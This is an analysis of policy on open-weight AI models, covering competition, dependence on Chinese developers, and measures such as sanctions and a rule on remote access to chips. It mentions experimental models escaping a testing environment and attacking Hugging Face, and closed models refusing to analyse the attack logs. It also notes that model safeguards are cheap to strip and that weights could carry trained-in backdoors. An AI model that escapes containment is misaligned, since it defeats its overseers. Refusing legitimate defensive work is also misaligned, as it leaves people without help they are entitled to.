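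In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict the open model weights then available, but to collect evidence about their risks and prepare to act if the evidence changed. It judged a release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged open-weight models, partly because countries that adopt them may come to depend on American technology.

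In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published principles for AI models in 2023, one of which was a lasting diversity of business models, both open and closed. In 2024 it counted more than 90 partnerships and investments linking a few large technology companies with AI developers. Its inquiry into cloud services, which ended in July 2025, found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40% of British customers' spending. Even at 30% each, the two would contribute 1,800 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration.

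The European Commission began investigating in November 2025 whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should face the Digital Markets Act's strict rules for "gatekeeper" companies. The EU's AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude models whose licences require some commercial users to obtain separate permission, so Kimi K3 probably does not qualify. Ramakrishnan reports that the Commission has since proposed that public bodies buying AI should consider open-source products first.

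American, British and European officials have therefore mostly welcomed open weights as a source of competition between models, and have focused their inquiries on cloud providers and their partnerships with developers. The worked example supports that division of effort, because publishing more weights would do little to reduce the market power of a cloud provider that most hosts have to rent from.

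### What access means in practice

Buyers often mean price when they talk about access. Hosts of open-weight models usually charge much less per token than providers of closed models, but a cheap service can still disappear or become expensive. Mozilla reports that 31% of buyers in a survey it commissioned gave priority to licence terms and 26% to ownership. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists similar reasons for adoption, including the ability to audit a model, change it and keep data private.

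Running a model on one's own hardware usually means using a less capable one. Mozilla reports that the best model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the top model on Artificial Analysis' index, and the best that fits on a single GPU scores 23 points below. The gap matters a lot for difficult programming but much less for narrow tasks. For example, farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. Mozilla also counts 47 countries that restrict foreign processing of sensitive data, where a local model may be the only lawful choice for some work.

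Adaptation matters most to people whom developers have little reason to serve. For example, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Large companies also adapt models, and Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States.

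Access also means being able to keep using a model after its supplier withdraws it. The American order that took Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 applied only to foreign nationals, but Ramakrishnan explains that Anthropic could not cut them off selectively. Every customer therefore lost the model without warning.

Ramakrishnan calls the alternative a right of exit and proposes measuring it by the weeks of engineering work a move would take. By that measure, open-weight models can also be hard to leave. The food delivery company DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Unlike Fable's customers, however, a company holding the weights can keep running the old model during those six months. It still depends on its suppliers of chips, servers and security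 updates.

A supplier can also block particular uses of its model. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models that had escaped a testing environment attacked Hugging Face. The company's staff asked leading closed models to analyse the attack logs. According to Kostanyan, the closed models refused because their safety rules classed the work as hacking, so the staff used the open-weight GLM 5.2.

### Why open models reach production less often

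In May 2026, the research firm SlashData worked with Mozilla to survey 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to their applications. Half used both open and closed models, 29% used only open ones and 21% used only closed ones, according to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*. In total, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones.

| Share of each kind's users | Open models | Closed models |
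|---|---|---|
| Run a pilot | 60% | 65% |
| Run in production | 51% | 63% |
| In production, companies of 2 to 50 people | 53% | 54% |
| In production, companies of more than 1,000 people | 57% | 73% |

The two rows on company size cover 954 professional developers. Large companies put open models into production only slightly more often than small ones. SlashData argues that the gap would be much wider if money or expertise were the obstacle, and concludes that the tools for hosting, upgrading and managing open models are still incomplete. The developers' own answers support this, since only 17% complained that open models were not good enough, fewer than named computing costs or maintenance. Mozilla finds that teams that gave up on open models mention operational problems more often than teams that stayed, while cost and compliance worry both groups about equally.

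Two other explanations are plausible. Developers can download an open model for free and try it for an afternoon, so more of the trials of open models may never have been serious. Large companies may have the engineers to run open models but also lawyers who object to Chinese ones. Security, privacy or compliance was the second most common complaint, at 26% overall and 39% in South Asia.

The 12-point gap also makes open models look less common in production than they are. Among all the developers surveyed, about 40% run an open model in production (51% of 79%) and 45% a closed one (63% of 71%). But counting developers gives a hobbyist's application the same weight as a bank's, which helps explain why open models do much better in this survey than in spending data. Mozilla has campaigned for open software since its founding, but that is unlikely to explain a production gap that favors closed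 models.

### Dependence on Chinese developers

DoorDash's estimate comes from an investigation that the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China began in April 2026. The committees examined how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, use Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb's Qwen models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

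Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything. In this respect they are better off than a company that rents a closed model, because no Chinese company can raise their price or switch off their servers. Airbnb says that most of its AI work runs on American models and that it uses Chinese ones only through American providers.

American companies depend on Chinese developers for future releases. The committees note that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, Airbnb could keep using its Qwen models for years, but Fireworks or Together AI would soon have little to sell that customers wanted, unless American or European developers filled the gap. Ergo and Muse Spark Open have since made that gap easier to fill.

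The committees compare Chinese models to the network equipment that small American telephone companies bought from Huawei because it was cheap. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Model weights are easier to replace than radio equipment because a company can install another model without replacing hardware, but they are harder to trace because anyone can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product.

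### The case for restriction

In September 2026, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. It performed about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that its developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks to date. The committees say that anyone can remove such a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They point to a series of break-ins at South Korean banks and other financial companies in the autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese tool running a DeepSeek model.

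Economists call this harm an externality because hosts and buyers do not pay for it. A host of GLM earns money on each token it sells and its customers get cheap programming help, while a bank with no part in the sale pays for the break-in. Price competition between hosts does nothing to reduce this cost. Closed developers do not bear the full cost of misuse either, but they can ban an account, watch for suspicious requests and correct a fault for every user at once. A host can do the same for its own customers, but nobody can do it for people who run the weights themselves.

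Kostanyan answers, as the NTIA did, that the right measure is marginal risk. If an attacker can already get similar help elsewhere, publishing weights adds little danger, and defenders gain a tool that no supplier can refuse them. The Hugging Face case supports the claim about defenders. The claim about attackers has become weaker as open models improve, because marginal risk depends on which tools attackers already have. An open model that matches one whose developer withheld it adds more risk than Llama 2 did. But restricting hosts would not reduce that risk much, because the weights are already on thousands of machines and criminals do not need a licensed American host.

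The committees' second concern is hidden behaviour. A developer could train a model to respond harmfully to rare inputs, and ordinary tests might never reveal it. The committees accept that running the model on American servers greatly reduces the risk that user data will reach China, but this does not protect against harmful behaviour already trained into the weights. Outsiders can study published weights, though nobody can yet interpret them well enough to rule out a backdoor. A foreign developer's closed models would be even harder to check.

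The complaint most relevant to competition is copying. If a rival can train on a closed model's answers and give the result away, the original developer pays for research that benefits others. Buyers and hosts enjoy lower prices in the meantime, but they would also lose out later if closed developers invested less. Anthropic's record spending on research does not suggest that this has happened so far. Closed developers can also defend themselves directly. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic began preventing customers from editing a conversation's history, a technique for extracting the model's reasoning. Stopping American hosts from selling a copied model would reduce the copier's income, but only if the copier charges hosts.

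### What Washington accused Moonshot of

On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of breaking American export controls to build Kimi K3 and of secretly copying Anthropic's Fable model through large-scale distillation, against the terms of service. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, "likely" for training. He also said Moonshot changed its methods of access to avoid detection. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment and that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with Kratsios.

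Kratsios made the accusation in a post on X that did not set out his evidence. The dates leave some doubt about how much Moonshot used Fable to train K3. Fable 5 was on public sale for three days in June and again from 1 July, so Moonshot had less than three weeks of ordinary access before it unveiled K3 in mid-July. That could be enough to improve the last stage of training, but not to train a model of 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch. Moonshot may also have copied older Claude models or gained access to Fable earlier.

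Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could impose sanctions on Chinese companies that had stolen American technology through distillation. In June, a panel from several government departments had already approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

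### What each measure would do to hosts

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Effect on an American host |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on government purchases | Partly in place | Loses some public customers for Chinese models |
| Public disclosure by companies that use Chinese models | Under discussion | Some customers may ask for other models |
| Entity List entry | Zhipu is on the list; DeepSeek and Moonshot are not | Can keep selling weights, but cannot freely send technology to the developer |
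| Sanctions on a developer | Threatened in July | Cannot sign or pay under a licence such as K3's |
| Ban on Chinese open weights | Debated and declined | Loses most of the open models its customers now pay for |
| Licences for remote access to chips | In force since 19 November | Needs a licence to supply large amounts of foreign-based computing to Chinese companies |

The Entity List controls what Americans send to a company. Zhipu is on the list, yet dozens of hosts, many of them American, sell its GLM 5.3. This suggests that *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) is wrong to describe an entry as effectively blocking American access to a company's technology. Adding Moonshot to the list would hurt it more by making American chips and software harder to buy than by removing K3 from American servers.

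Sanctions would work differently, and K3's licence makes them more effective. A host above the $20 million threshold may sell K3 only under an agreement with Moonshot. If the government prohibited dealings with Moonshot, the host could not keep that agreement and so could not lawfully sell the model. Smaller hosts could still sell K3 under the licence without an agreement, but few of them can afford the hardware. Interconnected describes a less drastic tool, a rarely used rule that lets the Commerce Department block transactions with companies from hostile countries when it sees a security risk. The rule would be hard to apply to DeepSeek's models, which hosts can sell without an agreement.

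A ban on Chinese open models would force independent hosts to rebuild most of their business around American and European ones, because Chinese models account for most of American companies' spending on open models. Hosts need approval from Amazon or Meta to offer the strongest alternatives, Ergo and Muse Spark Open. A ban would give Amazon more bargaining power over hosts that compete with its own cloud, and would probably raise the prices those hosts charge.

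The disclosure plan would affect deployers first. Reuters reported on 18 November that the Treasury and Kratsios's office had discussed making companies such as Airbnb disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Officials wanted to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger Beijing or American industry. A customer worried about its reputation could switch to an American model on the same host, so the host would lose less than Moonshot or Alibaba.

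### The November rule on remote access to chips

American export controls already prevented companies from shipping the best chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) largely prevents this. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing to a company headquartered in China, or whose parent is. Data centres that already provide such computing must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or face restrictions on future supplies. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

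The threshold for a significant volume is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it counts for about 15,800:

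12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

In early 2025, DeepSeek served its models on 1,800 chips, which would count for more than twice the limit. The limit applies to linked data centres combined, so a host cannot avoid it by spreading one Chinese customer's work over several connected sites. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with many sites consider separating Chinese customers' computing from everyone else's.

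The rule should not stop a host from running Kimi for its own customers in Europe or America, because the host is providing computing to those customers. But the rule covers computing "to or for" a Chinese company, so it could be read to cover a host that takes overflow from Moonshot's own service. The main effect on hosts is indirect. Moonshot and DeepSeek will find it harder to serve foreign customers themselves, which gives them another reason to publish weights and let other companies host the models. They will also have less computing for training, which could leave hosts with weaker models to sell.

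The rule also extends the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. American cloud providers can therefore expand in Singapore more easily than local hosts can, which may make the cloud markets in those countries more concentrated.

Bresnick and his co-authors support the rule, although it does not stop American data centres from serving Chinese models. The government's other response is to encourage American models. In September a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The House committees' recommendations of 20 November also put building an American alternative first, ahead of tracing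 where Chinese models are used and penalising companies that copy American ones.

By early December the government had not punished Moonshot over K3, and American hosts were still selling it. The chip rule is in force, and the Bureau of Industry and Security is taking public comments on it until 19 January 2027.
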